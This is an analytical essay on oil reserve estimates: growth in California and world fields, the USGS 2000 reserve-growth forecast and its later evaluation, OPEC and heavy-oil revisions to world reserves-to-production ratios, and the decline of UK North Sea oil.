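Tennyson examined all 52 giant oil fields in California, those with an estimated ultimate recovery above 100 million barrels. For each field, Tennyson compiled annual production, reserves and well counts as far as records allowed, using a 1924 paper, engineers' surveys of the 1930s, the *Oil & Gas Journal* and state reports. Tennyson then compared changes in estimated recovery with the dates when companies found new pools or started injecting water or steam.

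Twelve fields kept growing long after the rest had stopped. Most of them dated from 1890 to 1920 and had reached 500 million barrels within two decades. They also had oil that water or steam could move. The other three-quarters grew quickly at first but hardly at all after 20 to 30 years, and nearly all of those were smaller than 500 million barrels.

High oil prices do not seem to have caused the late growth. The large increases at Kern River, Midway-Sunset and Wilmington began before prices jumped in the 1970s, and big upward revisions continued when prices were weak in the late 1980s and 1990s.

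Six of the 52 fields were offshore fields discovered between 1966 and 1981. Size estimates for three of them, Point Arguello, Beta and Carpinteria, fell within about ten years of the start of production. Point Arguello's oil came from cracked rock whose permeability varied greatly. Output fell faster than expected, and the operator sold the field. Tennyson argues that offshore companies were less likely to underestimate a field because they studied it thoroughly before developing it. The owners of the old onshore fields had rarely tried to estimate how much oil a field would eventually produce, and drilled more wells when it was profitable.

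### Why the famous examples mislead

Most of California's giant oil fields had stopped growing by the age of thirty. Kern River, which multiplied its reserves as an old field, is an exception, and writers who want to illustrate reserve growth naturally choose fields like it. Nationally, Tennyson found in *Regional Patterns in Growth of United States Giant Oil Fields, 1945-1998* that the estimated recovery of most of about 300 giant fields had been flat since the 1970s. Even these figures may overstate growth in the typical field, because they exclude fields too small to count as giants.

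Growth extended beyond a few well-known fields. In 1978 the analyst Richard Nehring published estimates for large fields that were meant to allow for future growth. Adelman and Lynch checked 39 of these fields in 1996, and in 22 the oil already produced plus the remaining reserves exceeded Nehring's most optimistic figure. If those fields were unusually large, this would fit Tennyson's finding that the biggest fields are the most likely to keep growing.

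A few such fields can also increase the total for a whole region. Hart Energy's *California's Old Giants Going Strong* attributes 98% of the state's net reserve additions from 1996 to 2000 to nine old fields, out of 207 then in production. Tennyson's *Recent and Potential Growth of Known Recoverable Oil in California, U.S.A* reports that past production plus proved reserves rose from 23.8 billion barrels in 1980 to 30.7 billion in 2004. Heating heavy oil in the San Joaquin Basin, which includes Kern River and Midway-Sunset, added more than 4 billion barrels of that increase, while new discoveries in the basin added about 55 million. A forecast would be badly wrong if it assumed either that every field would grow like Kern River or that none would grow because most had stopped. The USGS faced this problem on a larger scale when it applied growth curves from American fields to the whole world.

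### Kern River since its peak

In 1986 Kern River's reserves equaled about 19 years of output at its peak rate. By 2007 the field had produced roughly that much oil and still had enough left for about 16 years at that year's rate. But output had dropped to a little over 80,000 barrels a day, a decline that the ratio again did not show.

Laherrère calculated that output at the Kern River field had been falling by about 6% a year since 1999, extended the trend in output per well, and concluded that the field would have to close before 2020. Operators had meanwhile begun drilling horizontal wells into heated sand that the older wells had drained poorly. McNaboe and Shotts, in *Horizontal Well Technology Applications for Improved Reservoir Depletion, Kern River Oil Field*, reported in 2013 that more than 400 of these wells had added 17,000 barrels a day and slowed the decline to 1–2% a year.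 The field was producing about 70,000 barrels a day, compared with the less than 60,000 it would have produced if output had kept falling by 6% a year.

Kern River's reserves have much less room to grow now than they did in 1942. The field's recovery factor is already about twice the world average, which Thompson and colleagues put at around 34%. The USGS's average estimate in 2012 was that better recovery could add another 332 million barrels, or 14% of the total expected in 2006.

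## The US Geological Survey's 2000 forecast of reserve growth

In 2000 the U.S. Geological Survey estimated that oil fields already discovered outside the United States could add 612 billion barrels to their reserves by 2025. Earlier world forecasts had mostly omitted such growth. Because the Survey gave both an amount and a date, analysts could compare its estimate with what the fields later added.

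Two Survey researchers, Schmoker and Dyman (1998), had already concluded in *How perceptions have changed of world oil, gas resources* that future reserve growth was being "chronically underassessed". They compared the Survey's four previous world assessments. Between 1981 and 1993 its estimate of discovered reserves rose by 379 billion barrels, although producers extracted 254 billion barrels in that time. Additions must therefore have totaled about 633 billion barrels.

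An earlier forecast of new American discoveries was much too low because it left out reserve growth. Thompson and colleagues recount that the forecasters relied on the estimated sizes of known fields, which then doubled in less than ten years.

### How a growth function works

A growth function is a set of multipliers, one for each field age. To forecast a field's size, statisticians multiply its estimated ultimate recovery by the multiplier for its age. They work out the multipliers from large groups of fields because individual fields vary too much.

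*Graphical Comparison of Reserve-Growth Models for Conventional Oil and Gas Accumulations* (Klett, 2003) describes the procedure. Statisticians collect size estimates for the same fields over ten years or more and add up the estimates for fields discovered in the same year. They then divide each group's total by its total a year earlier. If fields discovered in 1970 had a combined size of 10 billion barrels in 1985 and 10.2 billion in 1986, the annual growth factor at age 15 is 1.02. The statisticians then line up the factors by age and fit a curve through them.

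Growth over a longer period works like compound interest at a rate that changes every year. If m(a) is the annual factor at age a, then

30-year multiplier at age a = m(a) × m(a+1) × … × m(a+29)

The Survey used records that American operators had to file with the government from 1977 to 1991. It fitted one curve to oil fields and another to gas fields, and averaged them. The result looks like this:

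| Age of field | Growth over the next year | Growth over the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 91% | 502% |
| 5 years | 5.4% | 96% |
| 15 years | 1.8% | 51% |
| 35 years | 1.1% | 29% |
| 60 years | 0.7% | 20% |
| 90 years or more | 0% | 0% |

Nobody had followed any of these fields for thirty years. The Survey combined short records from fields of different ages, much as demographers calculate life expectancy from a single year's death rates. This assumes that young fields will grow as older ones are growing now. They may grow less, because engineers now know more about a field when they first estimate its size. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico in which growth was lower after 1987, when companies were making wider use of three-dimensional seismic surveys.

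The forecast assumes no reserve growth after a field reaches age 90, because data on older fields are lacking. Klett calls this very conservative. A forecast starting in 1995 would have assigned no growth to Kern River, discovered in 1899.

### Applying the American curve abroad

Schmoker and Klett explain in *Estimating Potential Reserve Growth of Known (Discovered) Fields* that the Survey used American data for the rest of the world because records elsewhere were too incomplete and inconsistent to produce a world growth function. The Survey could have postponed the forecast or limited it to the few countries with good records, but it decided that ignoring world growth would be a larger error than using the American pattern. It described the result as preliminary.

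Commercial databases supplied the ages and sizes of 13,618 oil and gas fields, which held 97% of the oil discovered outside the United States. Suppose one of them was discovered in 1960. By the end of 1995 it had produced 600 million barrels and had reserves of 400 million, so its estimated ultimate recovery was 1,000 million. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The field's age is 1995 − 1960 = 35 years.
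2. The 30-year multiplier for that age is 1.291.
3. Its forecast size in 2025 is 1,000 × 1.291 = 1,291 million barrels.
4. Its forecast growth is 1,291 − 1,000 = 291 million barrels.

The growth equals 73% of the remaining reserves because the multiplier applies to the field's whole size, including oil already produced. If the latest size estimate dated from 1985, the Survey would have treated the field as 25 years old and applied 40 years of growth, which gives 1,485 million barrels.

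Adding up all the fields raised the total from 1,398 billion barrels to 2,010 billion, an increase of 612 billion, or 44%. That was almost as much as the 649 billion barrels the Survey expected companies could find in new fields. (Critics often quote a figure of 730 billion for growth, which also includes 76 billion barrels in the United States and 42 billion of natural gas liquids abroad.)

The Survey gave a 95% chance that growth would exceed 192 billion barrels and a 5% chance that it would exceed 1,031 billion. Schmoker and Klett derived this range by assuming a symmetrical triangular distribution with its peak at 612 billion and its lower end at zero, which put the upper end at 1,224 billion. The same method would have turned a central estimate of 300 billion into a range of about 95 to 505 billion. The range therefore did not measure how well American growth rates fitted other countries.

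Schmoker and Klett gave reasons why the estimate might be too low or too high. Growth could be higher abroad because many fields had been developed less intensively than American fields of the same age, or because technology would improve. It could be lower if foreign owners had studied their fields more thoroughly before publishing a first estimate, or if some countries had overstated their reserves.

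They also described the 612 billion barrels as oil that could be added to reserves. They did not try to predict how much companies would add, since that depended on the industry's whole future. A shortfall could therefore mean that the oil was recoverable but companies had invested too little to add it.

### Were American fields growing only on paper?

American companies reported only proved (1P) reserves, while most of the foreign estimates also included probable reserves (2P). Thompson and colleagues report that Jean Laherrère, who had criticized the claims made for Kern River, considered cautious reporting the main source of American reserve growth. If he was right, the Survey was correcting foreign estimates for a cautious bias that most of them did not have.

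Suppose a new field has a 1P estimate of 60 million barrels and a 2P estimate of 100 million. If it eventually yields 100 million, its reserves will have grown by 67% in American records, even though the engineers' best estimate was right from the start. If statisticians apply the same growth to the 2P estimate of an identical foreign field, they will forecast 167 million barrels, which is 67 million too many.

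1P and 2P estimates of a field's size differ less in older fields, because they differ only in how much of the oil still in the ground they include. The 1960 field in the worked example had 2P reserves of 400 million barrels. If its 1P reserves were 60% of that, its size on a 1P basis would be 840 million barrels, and reaching 1,000 million would count as growth of 19%. That is still about two-thirds of the 29% growth that the American curve gives for the field.

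Bentley, Mannan and Wheeler (2007), in *Assessing the date of the global oil peak*, argued more broadly for using 2P data. Using those data, they found that more than 60 countries had already passed their peak of conventional oil production. They wrote that proved reserves "contain no information about the true size of discoveries", because owners underreport them, overreport them or do not report them at all.

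2P estimates have grown too, which is the best reply to this objection. Schmoker and Klett studied 186 oil fields outside the United States that each held more than 500 million barrels. Between 1981 and 1996, their estimated ultimate recovery increased by 26%, or about 160 billion barrels. Under the American curve, a 25-year-old field would have grown by 21% over fifteen years. Thompson and colleagues found it striking that these fields grew faster than American functions predicted, even though the foreign estimates were 2P and the American ones 1P.

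Those 186 fields were all large, and large fields often grow more than small ones. In western Siberia, for example, fields of more than 1 billion barrels doubled in size over 19 years, while smaller ones grew by 19%. But a forecast of the world total depends mostly on large fields. The figures imply that the 186 fields held about 775 billion barrels by 1996, equivalent to more than half the oil in the Survey's forecast.

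Critics have a stronger case with young fields. Large British offshore fields grew by about 50% on average in the 27 years after production began, according to estimates that appear to be 2P. Under the American curve, a five-year-old field would have grown by 89% over the same length of time. This gap has a limited effect on the world total, because about 90% of the oil in the Survey's forecast was in fields more than 15 years old.

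### Backdating

People also disagree about when the extra oil should count as discovered. Public statistics record a revision in the year someone makes it. The industry database that the Survey used, now owned by IHS, instead backdates it to the year when explorers found the field. An imaginary region shows the difference, in billions of barrels:

| Decade | First estimates of new fields | Upward revisions to 1960s fields | Production | Reserves as reported at the time | Discoveries after backdating | Reserves after backdating |
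|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| 1970s | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| 1980s | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 3 | 18 |
| 1990s | 2 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 14 |

Reserves as reported at the time rise in every decade, so the region seems to be adding oil faster than it uses it. Backdating assigns the 10 billion barrels of revisions to the 1960s. Discoveries then fall from 20 billion barrels a decade to 2 billion, and reserves have been shrinking since the end of the 1970s. Both methods give the same final reserves of 14 billion barrels.

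Reserves reported at the time show the amount of oil that companies then believed they could produce. Backdated figures give a better measure of what explorers found in each period, and so of whether new fields are getting scarcer. By that measure, world oil discoveries have declined since 1964, even though proved reserves have risen.

Backdated figures also tend to make recent exploration look worse than it will prove to be. The 1960s fields in the table have had two decades of upward revisions, while those found in the 1990s have had none. If the newer fields also grow, later editions of the database will show more oil discovered in the 1990s. A forecaster who extends the decline in discoveries without allowing for this growth will forecast too little oil.

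The practice also lets analysts measure reserve growth by comparing estimates for the same fields in old and new editions of the database.

### Scoring the forecast

Klett, Gautier and Ahlbrandt (2007), in *An Evaluation of the USGS World Petroleum Assessment 2000*, published the data behind such a comparison. It covered the eight years from 1996 to 2003, or 27% of the forecast period:

| | Estimate to 2025 | Added by end of 2003 | Share of estimate |
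|---|---|---|---|
| Oil from reserve growth (billion barrels) | 612 | 171 | 28% |
| Oil from new fields (billion barrels) | 649 | 69 | 11% |
| Gas from reserve growth (trillion cubic feet) | 3,305 | 1,699 | 51% |
| Gas from new fields (trillion cubic feet) | 4,669 | 458 | 10% |

Oil fields grew almost exactly on schedule. (The American curve puts slightly more growth in the early years, so about 30% would have been a fairer target.) But the Survey had applied the same curve to gas fields, which grew nearly twice as fast as expected, so the method was less reliable than the result for oil alone suggests.

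Of the 171 billion barrels, 83 billion came from the Middle East and North Africa, where many reserve figures are hard to check. Central and South America added 37 billion and the former Soviet Union 19 billion. Estimates for South Asia fell by about 1 billion. The Survey had made no regional forecasts, so these figures cannot show whether the American curve worked equally well everywhere.

Bentley and colleagues questioned how much of the increase was real growth. Stark and Chew counted 465 billion barrels of growth worldwide between 1995 and 2003, but attributed 290 billion of it to new and revised data and only 175 billion to what they called "classic" reserve growth. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the new and revised data included fields missing from earlier editions of the database and better figures for fields it had described poorly.

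It is unclear how far this undermines the score. If only the same share of the 171 billion barrels was classic growth, then growth was only about 64 billion barrels, or 11% of the forecast, well behind the forecast pace. But the two counts covered different areas. Klett and his co-authors left out the United States and Canada and started from the fields in the original assessment, so they may already have excluded much of the new data.

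Thompson and colleagues later checked the forecast by comparing the 2000 and 2007 editions of the database. Outside the United States, estimates for fields discovered before 2000 had risen by 13.9%. Steady growth toward the Survey's forecast of 44% would have produced a rise of about 10% in those seven years. Growth was again at least as fast as forecast, but Saudi Arabia and Iran together accounted for more than half of the worldwide increase, and estimates for Russian fields rose by only 3%.

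Thompson and colleagues concluded that it was premature to call the forecast discredited or too optimistic. They also warned that the forecast's errors might have canceled each other out. Both checks used the same commercial database, so the second could not settle doubts about the data used in the first.

### The 2012 estimate

The Survey later replaced the growth curve with a method that looks more closely at individual fields. Klett (2011), in *New U.S. Geological Survey method for the assessment of reserve growth*, describes the calculation, which amounts to

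potential growth = oil in place × recovery factor − oil already produced − remaining reserves

Assessors estimate ranges for the oil in place and the recovery factor, then combine them to get a range for growth. This lets them account for a field's geology and the methods its operators could use, which a curve based only on age leaves out.

Klett, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of potential additions to conventional oil and gas resources*, estimated potential growth outside the United States at 665 billion barrels, 53 billion more than the earlier estimate. Because the new estimate started from later data and covered only fields with at least 500 million barrels of oil in place, or the equivalent in gas, the difference does not mean that the earlier one was too low by that amount.

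It also still relied on American experience. Klett, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *U.S. Geological Survey assessment of reserve growth outside of the United States*, explain that assessors studied large American fields in detail and used them as models for foreign ones. The assessors assumed that the extra oil would come on top of 2P reserves, which makes the comparison with foreign estimates clearer but does not show that foreign operators will get as much from their fields as American ones do.

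The 2000 forecast covered the thirty years to the end of 2025, and there appears to be no evaluation of the full period. The more recent of the two checks stops in 2007, with 60% of the period remaining. A final evaluation would have to follow the original fields to 2025 and separate real growth from corrections to the database. Few analysts could attempt it, because the field data are expensive and confidential. The free national statistics are not a substitute, because they do not separate the growth of old fields from the discovery of new ones.

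## World oil reserves and the revisions since the 1980s

National statistics are also the basis of the published ratio for the whole world. In the late 1940s the world had about 20 years of proved reserves at the rate of output then. It now has about 49 years, although output is more than ten times as large:

| Year | Proved reserves (billion barrels) | Output (billion barrels) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
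| 1948 | about 70 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1970 | 455 | 15 | 31 |
| 1980 | 683 | 23 | 30 |
| 1990 | about 1,000 | 24 | 42 |
| 2004 | 1,189 | 29 | 40 |
| 2015 | 1,698 | 33 | 51 |
| 2020 | 1,732 | 32 | 53 |
| 2025 | 1,773 | 36 | 49 |

The table combines estimates from several sources. The 1948 and 1990 rows are approximate. The 1970 row comes from *The Limits to Growth*; other estimates of the ratio for the early 1970s are closer to 35 years. The reserves for 1980 and 2020 are BP's figures, as listed in Gapminder's *Known Reserves of Oil and Gas*, and the ratios for those years come from Nabetani's *Overview for the industrial trend of exploration and development* (2024). Petroleum Review (2006) reported the 2004 reserves and a ratio of 40 years, and Perkins (2016) reported the 2015 figures for S&P Global. Most of the output figures from 1970 to 2020 are reserves divided by the ratio.

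The world's reserves-to-production ratio for oil rose by about twelve years in the 1980s and by about ten between 2004 and 2015, although people in the German oil industry joke about an "oil constant" because the world always seems to have 40 years of oil left. Both rises came mainly from a few very large additions to reserves that had little to do with new discoveries.

### Figures since 2020

BP compiled the best-known series of reserves data until 2022, then handed its annual review to the Energy Institute. The reserves data stop in 2020, and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) again did not update them. Articles that still give the world 53 or 54 years of oil are therefore using data from a year when the pandemic had cut output, which raised the ratio.

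Robin Mills, who runs the consultancy Qamar Energy, explained the decision in The National's *Oil reserves* (2024). Some governments complained when BP published figures they considered too low, and other organizations were already producing their own. Mills thought interest in reserves figures had also faded because people now worried less about supply and asked instead when demand for oil would peak.

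The 2025 row uses the preliminary count in Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves* (December 2025). It put output at 98.75 million barrels a day, or 36 billion a year, which gives a reserves-to-production ratio of 49 years.

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) publishes a lower total. BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026) reports OPEC's figure for the end of 2025 as 1,573 billion barrels, about 200 billion less than the journal's, largely because OPEC leaves out most of Canada's oil sands. OPEC's figures still give a longer ratio, 58 years, because its output estimate covers only crude oil and omits the liquids that come from natural gas. Rigzone's *OPEC Report Shows Oil Demand Reached Over 105MMBpd in 2025* gives that estimate as 74.85 million barrels a day.

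Neither organization checks the reserves underground. Oil & Gas Journal changes a country's figure only when it receives evidence for a change. It takes the figures for OPEC members from OPEC, which gets them from the members. OPEC members account for about 70% of the journal's world total.

### OPEC's revisions in the 1980s

Between 1984 and 1988, five OPEC members around the Persian Gulf raised their declared reserves by 237 billion barrels, equal to a third of the world total in 1980. Ali Hussain, who had worked in OPEC's economics and finance department from 1981 to 1986, listed the increases in Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005). Hussain also pointed out that the figures then barely moved for years, however much oil the countries produced. All amounts are in billions of barrels:

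| Country | Year of increase | Increase | Later figure | Period with little or no change | Production in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 | 96.5 | 1991–2002 | 7.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 | 98.1 | 1987–1995 | 6.7 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 | 92.9 | 1986–1993 | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 | 100 | 1987–1995 | 4.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 | about 261 | 1991–1997 | 20.9 |

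(Counts for the whole of OPEC give a larger increase. Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Definition and interpretation of reserve estimates*, put it at about 300 billion barrels, or 80%.)

The usual explanation is that the countries wanted larger production quotas, which OPEC members use to limit output and support the price of oil. According to Hussain, each country's quota in the 1980s depended partly on its reserves. Thompson and colleagues describe this link as a proposal by OPEC's secretariat. Either way, a country that declared more oil could argue for a larger quota, and its neighbors then had a reason to declare more too.

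The timing supports this explanation. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, so if these countries had counted only oil that was profitable at the new price, their reserves should have fallen. They had not made discoveries large enough to account for the increases either. A figure could stay at exactly 96.5 billion barrels for twelve years only if additions matched production every year, which is very unlikely.

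But the quota explanation accounts only for when the countries raised their figures and leaves open whether the oil exists. Thompson and colleagues wrote that nobody could conclusively call the new figures overstated, because the countries may have had reasons to underreport before, and recovery factors had improved.

The United Arab Emirates' production suggests that its earlier reserve figure was too low. Before 1986 it declared about 34 billion barrels. It produced 14 billion from 1987 to 2004 and more than 1 billion a year since, so it has now extracted roughly everything it had declared, yet it remains one of the world's largest producers.

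Saudi Arabia's current reserves figure is the best supported. In 2019, before selling shares in the state oil company, the government announced the results of an audit by the American consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton. The audit took more than two years and put proved reserves slightly above the official number. Saudi Arabia had produced about 3 billion barrels a year since 1988, or some 90 billion in all. If the auditors were right that about 260 billion remained, the country's fields still held about 350 billion recoverable barrels in 1988, well above what the government declared that year.

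Iran's figures are harder to defend. Iran now declares 208.6 billion barrels, more than twice its 1993 total and enough for over a century at recent rates of output. The consultancy Rystad Energy, which applies stricter tests, estimates that Iran has almost 13 years of proved reserves, according to Petroleum Australia's *Global recoverable oil reserves top 1600 billion barrels*.

OPEC's total still tends to stay level. S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate, despite capex fears* (2025) reports that members' combined reserves were steady at 1,241 billion barrels in 2024, although they produced about 12 billion that year. Individual countries' figures do change, as in 2025, when Iraq lowered its figure by 5 billion barrels and the United Arab Emirates raised its own by 7 billion to 120 billion. Zawya's *UAE oil reserves grow by 7bln barrels in 2025* links the Emirates' recent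 increases to discoveries and better recovery, and notes that the country has since decided to leave OPEC, so quotas will no longer give it a reason to declare larger reserves.

### Oil sands and the Orinoco

The second rise in the world ratio came from two deposits of very heavy oil that geologists had known about for decades. In Alberta, Canada, companies either dig up sand soaked in bitumen, a nearly solid form of oil, or heat it underground with steam, as at Kern River. Around 2003, statisticians began counting about 175 billion barrels of this oil as proved reserves, which raised Canada's total from about 5 billion barrels to 180 billion. BP left most of the oil sands out of its world total until the early 2010s.

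In McKelvey's terms, the oil moved up the box from unprofitable to profitable, and later production has supported the change. Oil & Gas Journal reports that oil-sands output was heading for a record in 2025 and that Canada was producing more than 6 million barrels a day. At 6 million barrels a day, Canada's present reserves of 170 billion barrels would last about 78 years.

Venezuela's reclassification is much more doubtful. The country raised its declared reserves from about 80 billion barrels in 2005 to 297 billion by the start of 2011, mostly by counting extra-heavy oil in the Orinoco Belt, and overtook Saudi Arabia as the country with the largest. Our World in Data's *Oil proved reserves* (2025) notes that the Orinoco figures in BP's series come from announcements by the government and OPEC. Mills said in The National that companies may never be able to extract much of this oil, or to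 do so at a profit.

High oil prices may have justified part of the increase, but Venezuela did not remove the oil from its reserves when prices fell sharply after 2014 and again in 2020. In 2024 it still declared 303 billion barrels, which is more than 800 years of output at about 1 million barrels a day. A company that treated reserves as a working inventory would not pay to prove oil so far ahead.

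Nabetani attributes the long rise in the world ratio to a change in US rules. From January 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let US-listed companies count oil from mined sands as oil reserves, where it had previously treated the work as mining. The new rule can explain changes in those companies' accounts but not most of the change in the world total. Canada's national figure had jumped seven years earlier, Venezuela's government does not report to the SEC, and BP's country figures did not have to meet the SEC's definitions.

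Together the two reclassifications added about 390 billion barrels, roughly three-quarters of the increase in world reserves between 2004 and 2015. Without them the ratio in 2015 would have been 39 years, almost the same as in 2004, instead of 51.

### Write-downs by Shell and ExxonMobil

Listed companies have also had to cut their reported reserves when nothing had changed underground. The SEC defines proved reserves as oil and gas that a company is reasonably certain to recover from known reservoirs under existing economic and operating conditions. Shell had to make cuts because recovery was not reasonably certain, and ExxonMobil because recovery was not economic under existing conditions.

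In January 2004 Shell cut its proved reserves by about 3.9 billion barrels of oil and gas, or 20%. It had counted some projects too early, including the Gorgon gas field off Australia, which Shell and its partners had not yet committed to develop. Companies later produced the gas, but in 2004 it belonged in a less certain category. Twenty years later, as Mills observed, Shell was telling investors that it would produce three-quarters of its reserves by 2030, and presenting this as a strength.

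ExxonMobil's reserves fell because of a price rule. Since 2010, companies that report to the SEC have had to test their reserves against the average of the past year's first-of-month oil prices. They cannot use their own price forecasts, even if they base their investments on them.

Consider an imaginary oil-sands mine with operating costs of $35 a barrel, whose bitumen sells for $15 less than the benchmark price:

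| Average benchmark price | Price of bitumen | Margin per barrel | Proved reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $50 | $15 | 3 billion barrels |
| $43 | $28 | −$7 | 0 |
| $65 | $50 | $15 | 3 billion barrels |

In the earlier copper example, a lower price removed only the poorer ore from reserves. Here every barrel costs about the same to produce, so at a given price either all of the mine's oil counts as reserves or none of it does.

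ExxonMobil and its Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Oil, own Kearl, an oil-sands mine in Alberta. At the end of 2016, after two years of low prices, ExxonMobil removed all 3.5 billion barrels of Kearl's bitumen from its proved reserves. It kept the mine running and did not change its plans for future output. By the end of 2018, prices had recovered and most of the bitumen was back in its proved reserves.

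Canada's national reserves stayed at about 170 billion barrels throughout, so in 2016 the same bitumen counted in the country's reserves but not in the company's.

Write-downs like these hardly affect the world ratio, because the companies that must follow the SEC's rules hold little of the world's oil. Perkins reports that the five largest of these companies had less than 3% of proved reserves in 2016. The EIA found that 187 listed companies, which produced about half of the petroleum outside OPEC, held 231 billion barrels of oil and gas combined at the end of 2022.

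Some governments do apply a price test. Brazil cut its proved reserves by a fifth in 2015, partly because of lower prices. But Perkins found only a weak historical link between the oil price and BP's world total. If every country had followed the same rule as ExxonMobil, world reserves would have risen and fallen much more with the price.

### The ratio without the revised barrels

The published world ratio went from 30 years in 1980 to 49 in 2025. Taking out the 390 billion barrels of reclassified heavy oil, and then the 237 billion that the five Gulf countries added in the 1980s, removes nearly all of that increase:

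| Year | R/P as published | Without the reclassified heavy oil | Also without the 1980s OPEC increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1990 | 42 | 42 | 32 |
| 2004 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 2015 | 51 | 39 | 32 |
| 2020 | 53 | 41 | 34 |
| 2025 | 49 | 38 | 32 |

(The calculation divides by all oil output, including what now comes from heavy oil. Leaving that out would lengthen the adjusted ratios for recent years by about a year.)

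The adjusted ratio is steadier than the published one. Output grew by more than half over these 45 years, so adjusted reserves had to grow too for the ratio to stay near 32. They rose from 683 billion barrels to about 1,150 billion, while the world produced roughly 1,300 billion. Additions to reserves must therefore have been about 1,750 billion barrels, or between 1.3 and 1.4 for every barrel produced. New fields, growth in known fields and American shale supplied much of that total.

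Some of those additions are as hard to check as the ones in the 1980s. Iran, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates have declared about 175 billion barrels more since the mid-1990s. The five Gulf countries have also reported replacing everything they produced, at least 220 billion barrels since 1988 at the rates Hussain listed. Rejecting all of that as well would reduce the ratio to about 21 years. This is almost certainly too severe, because it treats every discovery and improvement in those countries as fictitious and ignores the Saudi audit.

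Experts have disagreed about the total by similar margins. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, thought world reserves might be overstated by up to half, because countries reported them loosely and the total included oil sands and bitumen. Petroleum Review argued in 2006 that the published total was too low even as a cautious estimate. Thompson and colleagues also thought it was probably too low, because adding up many fields' proved estimates understates their combined reserves.

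A world reserves-to-production ratio of 32 years would be about the same as in 1980, while a ratio of 21 years would be a third lower. If nothing had been added to the 1980 reserves, they would have run out by 2010 even with constant production.

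## UK North Sea oil after its 1999 peak

World additions to oil reserves have kept ahead of production for decades. In Britain, where almost all the oil comes from under the sea, reserves have shrunk since about 1994 because companies add less than they extract. The UK government's *Oil and Oil Products* (2026) puts peak output at 137 million metric tons in 1999. In 2025 it was just over 31 million tons, less than a quarter as much. (A ton of crude oil is about 7.5 barrels.)

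In June 1981 a member of Parliament asked how long North Sea oil would last if companies extracted no more than 100 million tons a year. An energy minister replied that 1,900 to 4,075 million tons remained, enough for 19 to 40 years, but called the rate arbitrary and doubted that the fields could sustain it for so long (Hansard, 1981). Another answer that year counted only proved reserves with production equipment installed or planned, which came to 8.07 billion barrels, or almost 11 years at the same rate (Hansard, 1981).

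The lowest of the minister's estimates implied that the oil would run out at the end of 1999, but output peaked that year. The highest estimate proved nearly right. Britain had produced 4,101 million tons by the end of 2025, including the oil extracted before 1981, and had 223 million tons left in reserves.

### Production and reserves since 1990

British statisticians use proved plus probable (2P) reserves as their central estimate. The figures below come from the UK government's *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026), with output converted to tons, and for 2014 from the UK government's *UK Oil Reserves and Estimated Ultimate Recovery 2015* (2015):

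| Year | Output (million tons) | 2P reserves (million tons) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 91 | 1,195 | 13 |
| 2000 | 126 | 1,010 | 8 |
| 2010 | 63 | 751 | 12 |
| 2014 | 40 | 716 | 18 |
| 2020 | 49 | 411 | 8 |
| 2025 | 31 | 223 | 7 |

UK oil output fell by 61% between 2000 and 2020, but the reserves-to-production ratio was about eight years in both years. The ratio was 18 years in 2014, when output was 71% below its 1999 peak.

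A change of definition accounts for part of the later fall. Until 2015 the government counted some discoveries as reserves while companies were still discussing whether to develop them. The UK government's *Appendix 1 Field Unit Version of UK Reserves Tables 2016* (2016) lists 645 million barrels of this oil at the end of 2014 and none a year later. Without this oil, the 2014 ratio would have been about 16 years.

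Proved reserves alone, the usual basis for international comparisons, equaled 9.4 years of output in 2014 and 5.6 years in 2024. The 2024 figure uses reserves from *UK Oil and Gas Reserves and Resources as at end 2024* (2025), by the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), the industry's regulator.

### How additions could fall so far

The reserves-to-production ratio stays steady when A/P = 1 + g(R/P). If the ratio is 8 and output falls by 5% a year, reserve additions need to be only 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6 times production. British output fell by almost 7% a year in the 2000s, so even smaller additions would have been enough to keep the ratio steady.

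The next table sets actual additions beside the share of production that companies would have had to replace to end each period with the ratio they started with. Reserves, additions and production are in millions of tons of oil:

| Period | Reserves at start | Additions | Production | Reserves at end | Share replaced | Share needed for a steady ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | 1,195 | 1,011 | 1,196 | 1,010 | 85% | 138% |
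| 2001–2010 | 1,010 | 616 | 875 | 751 | 70% | 42% |
| 2011–2020 | 751 | 132 | 472 | 411 | 28% | 64% |
| 2021–2025 | 411 | −13 | 175 | 223 | −7% | 15% |

In the 1990s companies replaced most of what they produced, but output was growing and the ratio fell. In the next decade they replaced less and the ratio rose, because output had halved. Only after 2010 did additions become too small even for a shrinking industry. (The 2015 change of definition lowers additions for that decade. Adding back the oil it removed would raise the share replaced from 28% to about 46%.)

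Additions to reserves have been slightly negative since 2020 because downward revisions have outweighed everything companies added. The North Sea Transition Authority's figures for 2024, which combine oil and gas, show how this can happen. Two newly approved fields added less than 50 million barrels of oil equivalent (gas converted to oil by its energy content), while operators cut their estimates for producing fields by a net 90 million, partly because they expected to close some of them sooner. Production that year was 401 million.

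If output fell by about 12% a year, the reserves-to-production ratio would stay at its 2025 level of 7.2 years even with no additions to reserves. In its long-range projections, the regulator assumes a slower decline of 9% a year (NSTA, 2026). If output fell at that rate from 2025 onward, future production would total about 315 million tons, roughly 90 million more than present reserves. The extra oil would have to come from undeveloped discoveries, further work on old fields or new exploration.

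### Growth in British offshore fields

Thompson and colleagues found that ten large British fields, each above 500 million barrels and including Forties and Brent, grew by an average of about 50% over 27 years, and none shrank. Smaller fields grew by only about 20%, and many of those discovered since 1980 shrank. These averages give every field equal weight. The government has since stopped publishing the field-by-field estimates behind them, partly because operators reported their reserves inconsistently.

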